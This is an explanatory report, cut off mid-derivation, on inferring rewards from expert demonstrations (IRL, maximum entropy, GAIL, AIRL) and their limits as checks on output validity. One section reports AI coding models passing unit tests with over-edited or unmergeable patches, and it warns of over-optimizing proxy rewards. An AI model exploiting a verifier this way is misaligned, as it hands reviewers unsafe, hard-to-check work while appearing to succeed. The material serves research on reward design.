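# Rewards learned from expert demonstrations and their limits as a check on validity

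## Why a reinforcement learner needs a check, and what experts can supply

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving each of its attempts a numerical score. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers have used this method to train programs that play video games and control robots, and they now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

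A reinforcement learning algorithm learns only from a number called the reward. Nothing in the training protects anything people care about that the reward omits. One remedy is to infer a second reward from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of expert work, and train the system on both rewards. The second reward is high for outputs an expert might have produced. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. The idea dates from the late 1990s, and since 2025 several groups have applied versions of it to language models.

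### States, actions and rewards

Consider, for example, a small robot in a corridor of four squares, with a charging dock on the fourth. The *state* is the robot's situation at a given moment, here the number of its square. The *action* is its next step, left or right. The *policy*, written π, is the robot's rule for choosing actions, expressed as a probability distribution. On square two, it might step right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. The *reward* is the number that follows each action. In this example, the designer sets the reward to 1 for the step that reaches the dock and 0 for every other step.

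The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a whole attempt, with later rewards reduced by a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1. From time $t$ the return is $G_t = \sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, in the standard notation also used in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026). With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from square one to the dock collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A robot that wastes two steps on the way gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so it will favour the direct route. It will not favour a robot that keeps off the walls, because the designer's reward has no penalty for touching them, and a robot that scrapes along the wall all the way to the dock also gets 0.81.

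A language model is also a policy, since it produces an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Its states and actions can be defined in two ways. In the fine-grained version, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus every token so far. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses this version with no discount and a reward of zero for every token until the last, which receives the score for the whole answer. In the coarser version, the prompt is the state, the entire answer is the action, and the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025) describes both versions. *RL in Name Only* (2025) argues that the usual training set-up reduces the fine-grained version to the coarser one, because each token is simply added to the text before it and the reward comes only at the end. The coarser version is enough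 when one score rates a whole answer, but the fine-grained version matters when individual steps are scored.

### Three ways to train

The simplest way to use expert work is to copy it. Developers collect demonstrations and train the model to give the experts' outputs a high probability. Roboticists call this behaviour cloning, and language model developers call it supervised fine-tuning.

A policy that copies an expert can fail when it reaches states the expert rarely visits. Careful drivers stay in the lane, for example, so recordings of their driving contain almost no examples of getting back into it. A policy trained on those recordings drifts a little, meets a view of the road that no recording covers, does something worse and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard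 bound. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, it can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, compared with about $T\varepsilon$ if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. This is because each of the $T$ steps carries a chance ε of the first mistake, which can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. For ε = 0.001 and $T$ = 100, the policy can make up to ten mistakes, compared with about 0.1 if they didn't compound.

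In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the right action, and the learner is retrained with those labels added to the data. Errors then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could have recovered quickly from the learner's mistakes. The expert must be available throughout training.

How much this matters in practice is less settled than the formula suggests. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to query an expert gives no improvement over plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need* (2024) accepts that many experiments have run into compounding error, but points out that the experiments favouring DAgger mostly did not separate its effect from that of the loss function used in training. So $T^2\varepsilon$ is best read as describing what can happen.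 Something like it does seem to happen with text. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on human short stories. The model's own stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops, which the researchers attributed to small errors building up.

The second way to train replaces the expert with a verifier, a program that checks an output against a fixed criterion such as a set of unit tests or the known answer to a sum. The reward is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. The learner practises on its own attempts, so it gets feedback in the situations it reaches and can find solutions that no demonstrator wrote. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to work on the Tülu 3 model in late 2024 and credits DeepSeek's R1 with making the method popular. The method suits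 mathematics and programming, where verifiers exist, but nobody has a verifier for whether an explanation is clear.

For qualities like that, developers take a third approach and train on a learned reward, which is the output of a second model fitted to human data. The familiar case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Lambert describes the method as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and warns that the score is a proxy at best, so training can over-optimize it. Researchers can also fit a reward to demonstrations alone, without comparisons, and this report is about that kind of learned reward.

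### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning on either kind of reward often comes with a leash. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, as a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and subtract a charge from the reward when the learner moves its probabilities away from the reference. The training objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

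where the average runs over prompts and over the learner's own answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, hence "KL penalty". Suppose the reference policy gave some answer a probability of one in a thousand and the learner now gives it one in ten. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 that answer costs 0.46, nearly half of what it earns by passing the verifier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes β as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. At β = 0 the leash is off, and according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the learner is then exposed to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had before.

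The penalty also partly protects against a faulty reward. Without it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. But the penalty doesn't measure quality, so it is the same for an elegant answer and a bloated one if training has raised their probabilities by the same factor.

### A fix that passes every test

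Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, give an example of what a verifier can miss. A short Python function has an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line, and they confirmed that the one-line patch passes all five of the task's tests. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, deleted five lines and inserted sixty, adding input validation, data type conversions, missing-value handling and a routine that resamples a curve. Its patch passes the same five tests, so a reward computed from them is 1 for both patches.

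A programmer would not rate them equally. Someone has to read the sixty lines, work out what changed and decide whether it is safe, and the changes can introduce a fault in behaviour that the five tests don't cover. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare a hundred pairs of passing patches without knowing which model wrote them. When a majority found one patch easier to review, it was the one with less unnecessary editing about 95% of the time. A short patch was enough to fix the bug. Among the models that passed on all five attempts at this function, typical patches ranged from two inserted lines to sixty.

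The obvious fix is to write the missing quality into the reward, as Zhu and colleagues did. In their training runs, a failed patch scores −0.2, and a passing one scores 0.1 minus its excess edit size. The excess is zero when the patch changes no more than the smallest repair does. A correct patch with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores worse than a broken one. A small model trained on correctness alone had an average excess of 0.189 on unfamiliar types of bug. Adding the edit-size penalty reduced that to 0.050 and slightly raised the pass rate.

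But that was possible because the missing quality could be named and measured, and because the researchers had planted the bugs themselves and so knew the smallest repair in advance. Neither is true of ordinary work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches by AI agents. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had in fact merged). The maintainers objected to poor style, violations of project conventions, and damage elsewhere in the code, and in some cases the patch did not fix the reported problem at all.

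The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt each and could not respond to a reviewer, so the proportion is a poor guide to current systems. The range of objections is a more durable finding. A penalty on edit size would address only some of those objections.

### What the demonstrations might add

A maintainer asked to list every ground for rejecting a patch could write down only some of them, and would probably think of another at the next review. Yet the maintainer's own patches mostly comply with the whole list, including the unwritten part. Since demonstrations hold this unwritten information about acceptable work, the proposal is that researchers infer a reward from them and use it beside the verifier, or instead of one where no verifier exists. Damani and colleagues argue that qualities such as readability and clarity have no reference answer to check against,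 but appear as a consistent pattern across many examples of human work. Their own system keeps the verifier and adds a classifier that learns to tell human outputs from the learner's. In bug fixing, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits close to human size.

One alternative to a learned reward is to train the model to copy human patches. Zhu and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on minimal repairs. The model fixed 93% of bugs of the types it had trained on but only 46% of bugs of other types, and its general coding score fell by almost half. It had learned the particular repairs in its training data. A learned reward could apply more widely because it can score any output, including one in a situation that no expert ever faced. The learner can then practise on its own attempts, as it does with a verifier. But the score may not be reliable in such a situation, because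 demonstrations record what an expert did without the reasons, and a collection of good patches contains none of the bad ones the expert would have rejected.

People can easily confuse three properties when they interpret a high score from such a reward. An output is *expert-like* if an expert is likely to have produced it, *acceptable* if an expert who examined it would approve it, and *valid* if it is correct or sound by the standard of the task, whoever produced or approved it. A reward inferred from demonstrations gives direct evidence only that an output is expert-like, but the people who use the output want it to be acceptable and valid. How far anyone should rely on such a reward therefore depends on whether expert-like outputs are also acceptable and valid.

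## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Suppose experts give one of three answers to a prompt. Answer A is complete and concise, B contains an unnecessary paragraph, and C leaves out a step. Experts write A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5%. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses percentages like these to infer a reward, which is a number for each answer. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, and the three classical methods make different ones.

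### Rewards that make the expert optimal

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the expert's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. It then describes every reward for which this is true.

Call the expert's action in each state $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$. The value of a state to the expert is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The expert is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the field, gives the condition as

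$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

A reward of zero in every state makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so optimality alone can't pick out a useful reward. Ng and Russell therefore choose, among the candidates, the reward that puts the largest margin between the expert's action and the next best one. They cap the reward's size, because multiplying a reward by a thousand would multiply the margin too. They also subtract from the margin a penalty, with weight λ, for the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. A standard linear programming solver can then find the reward.

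In the three-answer case, suppose the experts' policy is simply to write A. The condition then requires only that A's reward be at least as high as B's and C's. With rewards capped between −1 and 1 and no size penalty, giving A a reward of 1 and the others −1 produces the largest margin. When the penalty's weight λ is between 0.5 and 1, the solution gives A a reward of 1 and the others 0. When λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs any margin and all the rewards are zero again. B and C always get the same reward, although experts write B three times as often as C.

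These experts do not always write A. If their mixture of answers were optimal, C would have to earn exactly as much as A, because otherwise they could raise their return by never writing C. The 80/15/5 mixture is therefore optimal only if all three answers earn the same reward. Real demonstrations nearly always vary in this way.

Ng and Russell also give an algorithm for the usual case, where the researcher has only recorded trajectories. It repeatedly picks a candidate reward, trains a policy on it and compares that policy with the expert's. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as impractical but an important first step.

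### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give up on finding the right reward and look for a policy that does well whatever the reward is. They describe each state by a list of *features*, which are numbers such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these, $R(s) = w \cdot \varphi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

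$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\right].$$

Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected return is just $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose a learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, $\mu_E$. For any weights of length at most one, the difference between their returns is

$$|\,w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\,| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

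The true weights are among those covered, so the learner does as well as the expert to within ε, without anyone needing to know those weights.

To find such a policy, their algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a policy to be optimal for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a lead of more than ε over all the collected policies. Some mixture of those policies then matches the expert to within ε.

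The example with three answers shows how the reward changes as the algorithm runs. Each answer has its own feature, equal to 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, so the feature expectations are the percentages. The algorithm starts with a learner that picks at random. The weights that best separate the experts from this learner are proportional to (0.467, −0.183, −0.283), which is the experts' shares minus one third each. The best policy for that reward is always to write A, but experts write A only 80% of the time. The mixture of these two policies that comes closest to the experts gives shares of 80%, 10% and 10%. The experts differ from that mixture only in writing B more and C less, so the next reward is proportional to (0, 1, −1), and the best policy for it is always to write B. The algorithm can now stop, because a learner that picks at random 15% of the time, writes A 75% of the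 time and B the remaining 10% matches the experts' shares of 80%, 15% and 5% exactly.

The learner matches the experts perfectly, yet the last reward the algorithm used ranks B above A. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching the features, not on recovering the true reward. This seriously limits the reward's use as a check on outputs. The guarantee also applies to averages, so a learner that leaves out a step in 5% of its answers, as these experts do, satisfies it in full.

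Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards in a few regions. The method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than the copying methods they tried. The comparison somewhat favoured their method, because one of the copying methods acted at random wherever it had not seen the expert, and the features given to their own algorithm were the same regions they had used to build the reward.

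In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. In one style the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars. In another the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, and so ran into them. The collision feature averaged 0.06 in both demonstrations, but the method gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the driver who was trying to hit cars and 0.009 for the one who didn't avoid them. The theory doesn't promise sensible weights, but here the method separated a goal from a side effect, which a count of collisions could not have done. It also learned to reward collisions when the demonstrator sought them, because its only standard is the demonstrator's behaviour.

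### Maximum entropy

More than one policy can match the experts' feature averages. Suppose the only feature is whether an answer leaves out a step, and the experts' average is 0.05. A learner that writes B 95% of the time and C, which leaves out a step, 5% of the time has the same average, even though it never writes the experts' favourite answer.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) settle such cases with a rule from statistics. Of all the probability distributions that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the match allows. With only the missing-step feature, A and B get 47.5% each, because the feature doesn't distinguish between them, and C gets 5%.

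The rule also determines how probability depends on reward. Write $f_\zeta$ for the feature totals of a trajectory ζ (here, an answer) and $\tilde f$ for the experts' average. Maximizing the entropy $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$ while requiring $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ introduces one multiplier for each feature. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives $\log P(\zeta) = \theta \cdot f_\zeta - \text{constant}$, where θ is the list of multipliers. Hence

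$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain that the multipliers can be read as the weights of a reward. Under this reading, a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Experts usually choose the option with the highest reward, sometimes one with slightly less and rarely one with much less, so the 15% and the 5% become evidence about the reward instead of a contradiction.

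To fit the weights, researchers maximize the probability that the model gives to the demonstrations. The average log-probability is $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The first term has derivative $\tilde f$. The derivative of the second is $\sum_\zeta f_\zeta e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}/Z(\theta)$, which is the average of the features under the model itself. So

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

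the expert's feature average minus the model's. Each update raises the weight of whatever the experts do more often than the model and lowers the weight of whatever they do less often. It stops when the two averages agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again.

With one feature for each answer, a flat reward gives each answer a probability of one third, and the first gradient is (0.467, −0.183, −0.283). Adding this gradient to the reward raises A's probability to 50%. The next gradient is smaller, (0.299, −0.112, −0.187), because the model's probabilities are now closer to the experts'.

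| Answer | Experts' share | Flat model | First gradient | Model after one update | Fitted reward, with A at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.333 | +0.467 | 0.501 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.333 | −0.183 | 0.262 | −1.67 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.333 | −0.283 | 0.237 | −2.77 |

At the end of fitting, the model's shares equal the experts'. Since each share is proportional to $e^{r}$, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.15) = 1.67 and C's by ln(0.8/0.05) = 2.77. Only these differences are meaningful, because adding the same amount to all three rewards leaves every probability unchanged (a later section covers which rewards fit equally well).

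A learner trained on this fitted reward alone would write A every time, because A has the highest reward. To reproduce the experts' mixture of answers, training must also reward the learner for entropy. This entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability.

Economists derived the same formula from different assumptions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that maximum entropy IRL is the same model as dynamic discrete choice, which economists use to infer preferences from decisions such as choosing a job. In the economists' version, people always take the best option, but each option's value includes a random element that only the person choosing can see. In the maximum entropy version, experts choose randomly because the model gives them a bonus for randomness. When their scales match, the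 two versions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of behavioural data can show which one describes the experts, or whether the 5% who leave out a step had a reason or made a mistake.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes. They had GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. They described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining 7,403 trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best rival form of IRL gave 77.7%. So most of the gain came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only about one percentage point came from the maximum entropy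 formula. But the test does show that learned rewards can be useful beyond the trips they were fitted to, because what drivers dislike about a road does not depend much on where they are going.

### A fresh policy for every reward

The gradient includes the model's own feature average, which changes with every update to the reward. Recalculating that average takes one line for three answers, but for a long task it means working out how an agent would behave under the new reward, which is a complete reinforcement learning problem. The algorithm in Gleave and Toyer's primer therefore has two nested loops. The inner loop finds the policy for the current reward. The outer loop compares that policy's features with the experts', changes the reward slightly and starts the inner loop again. Rust's 1987 nested fixed-point algorithm, which Kang places among the economists' classical methods, has the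 same structure.

Ziebart and colleagues could do this for the taxi routes, even though the number of routes grows exponentially with their length, because they knew the whole road map. They could work backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often a driver would use each road. In most tasks, the learner has no such map and must find out by trial and error what a new reward favours.

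In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that, in the worst case, the standard algorithms need a number of interactions that grows like $|\mathcal{A}|^T$, for $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions and $T$ steps, even to get within half the maximum return of the expert. With two actions and thirty steps, that is about a billion interactions. The hard case is a branching tree with a reward at the end of a single branch. The learner may have to try nearly every branch to find the reward, and then search again after it moves. Swamy and colleagues point out that imitating an expert ought to be easier than solving a reinforcement learning problem from scratch, yet this method solves such a problem repeatedly.

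To address this, Swamy and colleagues also use the demonstrations to choose where the learner starts. Its attempts begin from states that the experts reached, so it doesn't have to find those states first. The number of interactions in each round then grows only polynomially with the length of the task. But in the worst case, errors compound with the square of the task's length, as they do in plain copying, so Swamy and colleagues recommend mixing these starts with ordinary ones. A robot or a car can't easily be put into an arbitrary state, but a language model can continue from any point in an expert's answer.

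*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for such restarts. The inner loop does more work than the task requires. Under the first reward in the three-answer example, it searches for the policy of always writing A, which earns 0.467 on average, although the aim is only to do as well as the experts, whose mixture earns 0.332. Ren and colleagues prove that it is enough to match the experts on average over the sequence of rewards. Their learner trains on both its own attempts and the experts' data, which keeps its search near the experts' behaviour. On simulated robot control tasks, it needed considerably fewer interactions than standard IRL, though its guarantees are weaker than those for restarts.

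Other researchers have tried to do without the inner loop. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reviews several of these attempts. One replaces the learned reward with a fixed one, which is 1 for matching a demonstration and 0 for anything else. Another fits the long-run value of each action directly and then derives a reward from it, which the review describes as not very accurate. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, also object that such methods sacrifice a good reward to get a good policy, and offer a single-loop algorithm meant to produce both. Benchmarks mostly measure the policy, so this difference is easy to miss in their results. A developer who only wants a capable robot can discard the reward after training, but must keep it if it will be used to check outputs. *Recursive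 Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives the nested loops as the reason it is so hard to learn a reward while demonstrations are arriving.

### Scores for answers no expert wrote

Copying the experts takes much less work than inferring a reward, and for the three answers almost nothing justifies the extra work. The fitted reward of each answer is the logarithm of its share plus a constant, so the rewards contain exactly the same information as the percentages. A model trained to copy the experts would have learned those percentages too.

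Inferring a reward has an advantage over copying a policy when the reward depends on features that many situations share. Abbeel and Ng give the usual argument, that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". For example, a policy for driving from the station to the airport doesn't help a driver reach the hospital, but a dislike of hard left turns applies to both trips. Zeng and Garcia add that an accurate reward lets researchers predict the best behaviour in a changed environment.

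A reward can also lead the learner to do something the expert never did. Swamy and colleagues describe a track with three rows, where the aim is to avoid the bottom row. The expert always stays in the middle because it doesn't need to leave room for slips. A learner that copies the expert also chooses the middle, even if it tends to slip down a row on its second step. A learner that practises and sees where its slips lead moves to the top row first to leave room for them.

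To score an unfamiliar answer, the three-answer model needs features that describe answers in general. One feature could count unneeded paragraphs and another could count missing steps. B differs from A by one unneeded paragraph and C by one missing step, so the fitted weights are −1.67 and −2.77. Answer D, which no expert wrote, has one fault of each kind. Its reward is −4.45 relative to A's, so the model gives it about one eighty-fifth of A's probability. This estimate seems reasonable, and the percentages alone could not have provided it.

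The figure of −4.45 is an extrapolation that assumes the two faults add up, though no demonstration contains both. The −3.35 for an answer with two unneeded paragraphs likewise assumes that the second is as bad as the first, but the experts might mind it much less or find it intolerable. An answer that is complete and concise but cites a paper that doesn't exist gets the same reward as A, because none of the three answers contains an invented citation and neither feature would detect one.

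Abbeel and Ng's theory allows for only small omissions of this kind. If the true reward differs slightly from the best weighted sum of features in every state, the learner's performance falls short in proportion to that difference. Omitting a feature for invented citations would make the difference large. Replacing the hand-picked features with a neural network lets the reward respond to things nobody thought to list, but the network still has to learn from the same demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer point out that two rewards can assign the same values to everything the experts did and still favour different behaviour in states the experts never visited.

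## How a classifier that spots expert work becomes a reward

One way to avoid the nested loops of maximum entropy IRL is to replace the fitted reward with a classifier. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a neural network to compute D, an estimate of the probability that an expert produced a given output. The learner receives a higher reward when D is higher. Damani and colleagues built their bug-fixing system on this method, known as GAIL.

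### Training the learner to pass as an expert

GAIL repeats four steps:

1. The learner makes a batch of attempts with its current policy.
2. The training program adjusts the classifier slightly, to raise D on the experts' demonstrations and lower it on the learner's attempts.
3. The classifier scores the attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the learner slightly so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
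4. The process starts again with the updated learner and classifier.

Neither update runs to completion before the other begins, so there is no inner loop. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Ho and Ermon's D is high for the learner's work rather than the expert's, and they use costs instead of rewards. If D is instead the probability that the work is the expert's, their reward is −log(1 − D).

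In the robot tasks, the classifier scores each state-action pair. A car that drifts out of its lane therefore scores badly until it steers back. Behaviour cloning cannot give this feedback.

Ho and Ermon derive the method from maximum entropy IRL. They prove that if IRL can choose any reward, a policy trained on the result (with the entropy bonus) produces every state–action pair exactly as often as the experts do. With a limited set of demonstrations, the learner could then never do anything missing from the recordings. Penalizing extreme rewards relaxes this requirement, and each penalty gives a different measure of how far the learner is from the experts. Ho and Ermon choose the penalty that makes this measure the best score any classifier could achieve at telling the learner from the experts. Up to a constant, this score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the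 distance between two distributions.

They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies already trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, report that GAIL can learn most of these tasks from about 200 recorded expert steps, but may need up to 25 million practice steps of its own.

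### What the best classifier computes

Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of expert and learner outputs. Write $p_E(y)$ for the probability that an expert produces output $y$, and $p_L(y)$ for the probability that the learner does. Standard classifier training maximizes the sum over all outputs of

$$p_E(y)\log D(y) + p_L(y)\log\bigl(1-D(y)\bigr).$$

A sufficiently flexible classifier can choose D separately for each output. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $p_E(y)/D(y) = p_L(y)/(1-D(y))$, and therefore

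$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+p_L(y)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p_E(y)}{p_L(y)}.$$

The second expression is the classifier's *log-odds*. It is the logarithm of a *density ratio*, which is how many times as often experts produce an output as the learner does. Log-odds of zero mean both produce it equally often.

In the three-answer example, B is padded and C is missing a step. The table compares the experts with two learners. The first is poorly trained and writes C half the time. The second has gone past the experts and almost always writes A.

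| Answer | Experts' share | First learner's share | D | Log-odds | Second learner's share | D | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.69 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −2.30 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.61 |

The scores look like a sensible judgement of quality when the classifier compares the experts with the first learner. The order is reversed for the second learner, and C, the answer with a missing step, gets the highest score. The classification is still correct. If the experts and the second learner each write a thousand answers, the experts produce 50 copies of C and the learner produces 10, so five out of six copies are expert work. Only the learner has changed between the two cases. The classifier measures how the experts differ from the current learner, and that agrees with merit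 only while the learner is worse than the experts in the relevant respect.

The comparison can also be made without a learner. *DexDICE* (2026) applies the same formula to recorded data, training two classifiers to estimate how each of two expert datasets differs from a third dataset. The resulting score stays fixed, but it still depends on the choice of the third dataset.

### A reward that goes flat

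If training succeeds completely, the learner writes A, B and C exactly as often as the experts do. D is then 0.5 for every answer, so every answer gets the same reward. Training should stop there, because nothing is left to imitate, but the classifier is now useless for checking outputs or training another learner. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reject GAIL's classifier as a reward for this reason in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A developer could save a copy of the classifier from earlier in training, but its scores would describe how the experts differed from the learner at that stage.

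The reward also goes flat when the classifier is too accurate. Two long essays are almost never identical, so a powerful classifier may be able to separate every expert essay from every essay by the learner. It then outputs nearly 1 for the experts and nearly 0 for the learner, and the learner's better essays score no higher than its worse ones. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) note in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that this can make the learner hard to train. Developers therefore deliberately weaken the classifier. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents and found that ordinary methods for preventing overfitting, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, often worked about as well as methods designed for adversarial training. On the easier tasks, the classifier did not need to be weakened.

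Real training rarely ends with a flat reward, partly because developers often keep the learner's old outputs and train the classifier on those too. Suppose the learner matches the experts, but half of the comparison answers come from the first learner in the table. The comparison set contains 50% A, 22.5% B and 27.5% C, and the log-odds are 0.47 for A, −0.41 for B and −1.70 for C. The reward therefore still favours A and pushes the learner to give A more often than the experts do. A statistical correction exists, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without it. Reusing old attempts reduced the amount of practice by a factor of about ten on average.

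For an output that neither the experts nor the learner has ever produced, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The classifier still returns a score, but that score depends entirely on how the network generalizes from other outputs.

### Separating the reward from the learner

The log-odds combine the experts' probabilities with the learner's, but the training program can compute the learner's probability, $\pi(y)$, for any output. Fu and colleagues build this number into the classifier. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses a classifier of the form

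$$D(y) = \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)}+\pi(y)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network and is the only part that classifier training adjusts. For this to equal the best classifier, $e^{f(y)}$ must equal $p_E(y)$, so $f(y) = \log p_E(y)$. The learner's probabilities have dropped out.

In the example, $f$ is −0.22 for A, −1.90 for B and −3.00 for C, whichever learner the classifier was trained against. For answer A, adding the log-odds to $\log\pi$ gives 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.22 with the first learner and −0.17 − 0.05 = −0.22 with the second. When the learner matches the experts, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL, but $f$ is still 1.67 higher for A than for B and 2.77 higher for A than for C, the same differences as in maximum entropy IRL.

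During training, the learner's reward is the log-odds, which for this classifier are

$$\log D(y) - \log\bigl(1-D(y)\bigr) = f(y) - \log\pi(y).$$

The average of −log π is the learner's entropy, so the learner maximizes $f$ plus the entropy bonus that the maximum entropy model requires. AIRL therefore solves the same problem as the older method without the inner loop.

For a task with one step, such as choosing among three answers, this achieves little, because $f$ again contains only what we could learn by copying the experts. An excellent answer that the experts seldom write would score as low as C.

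In a task with many steps, the classifier scores pairs of states and actions, and Fu and colleagues show that $f$ becomes the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is, counting everything that follows, than what the expert would get on average from that state. An advantage depends on the surroundings. For example, turning left is a good move while a wall blocks the right, but a bad one after somebody moves the wall. A learner trained in the new surroundings on the old advantages would still turn left.

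Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

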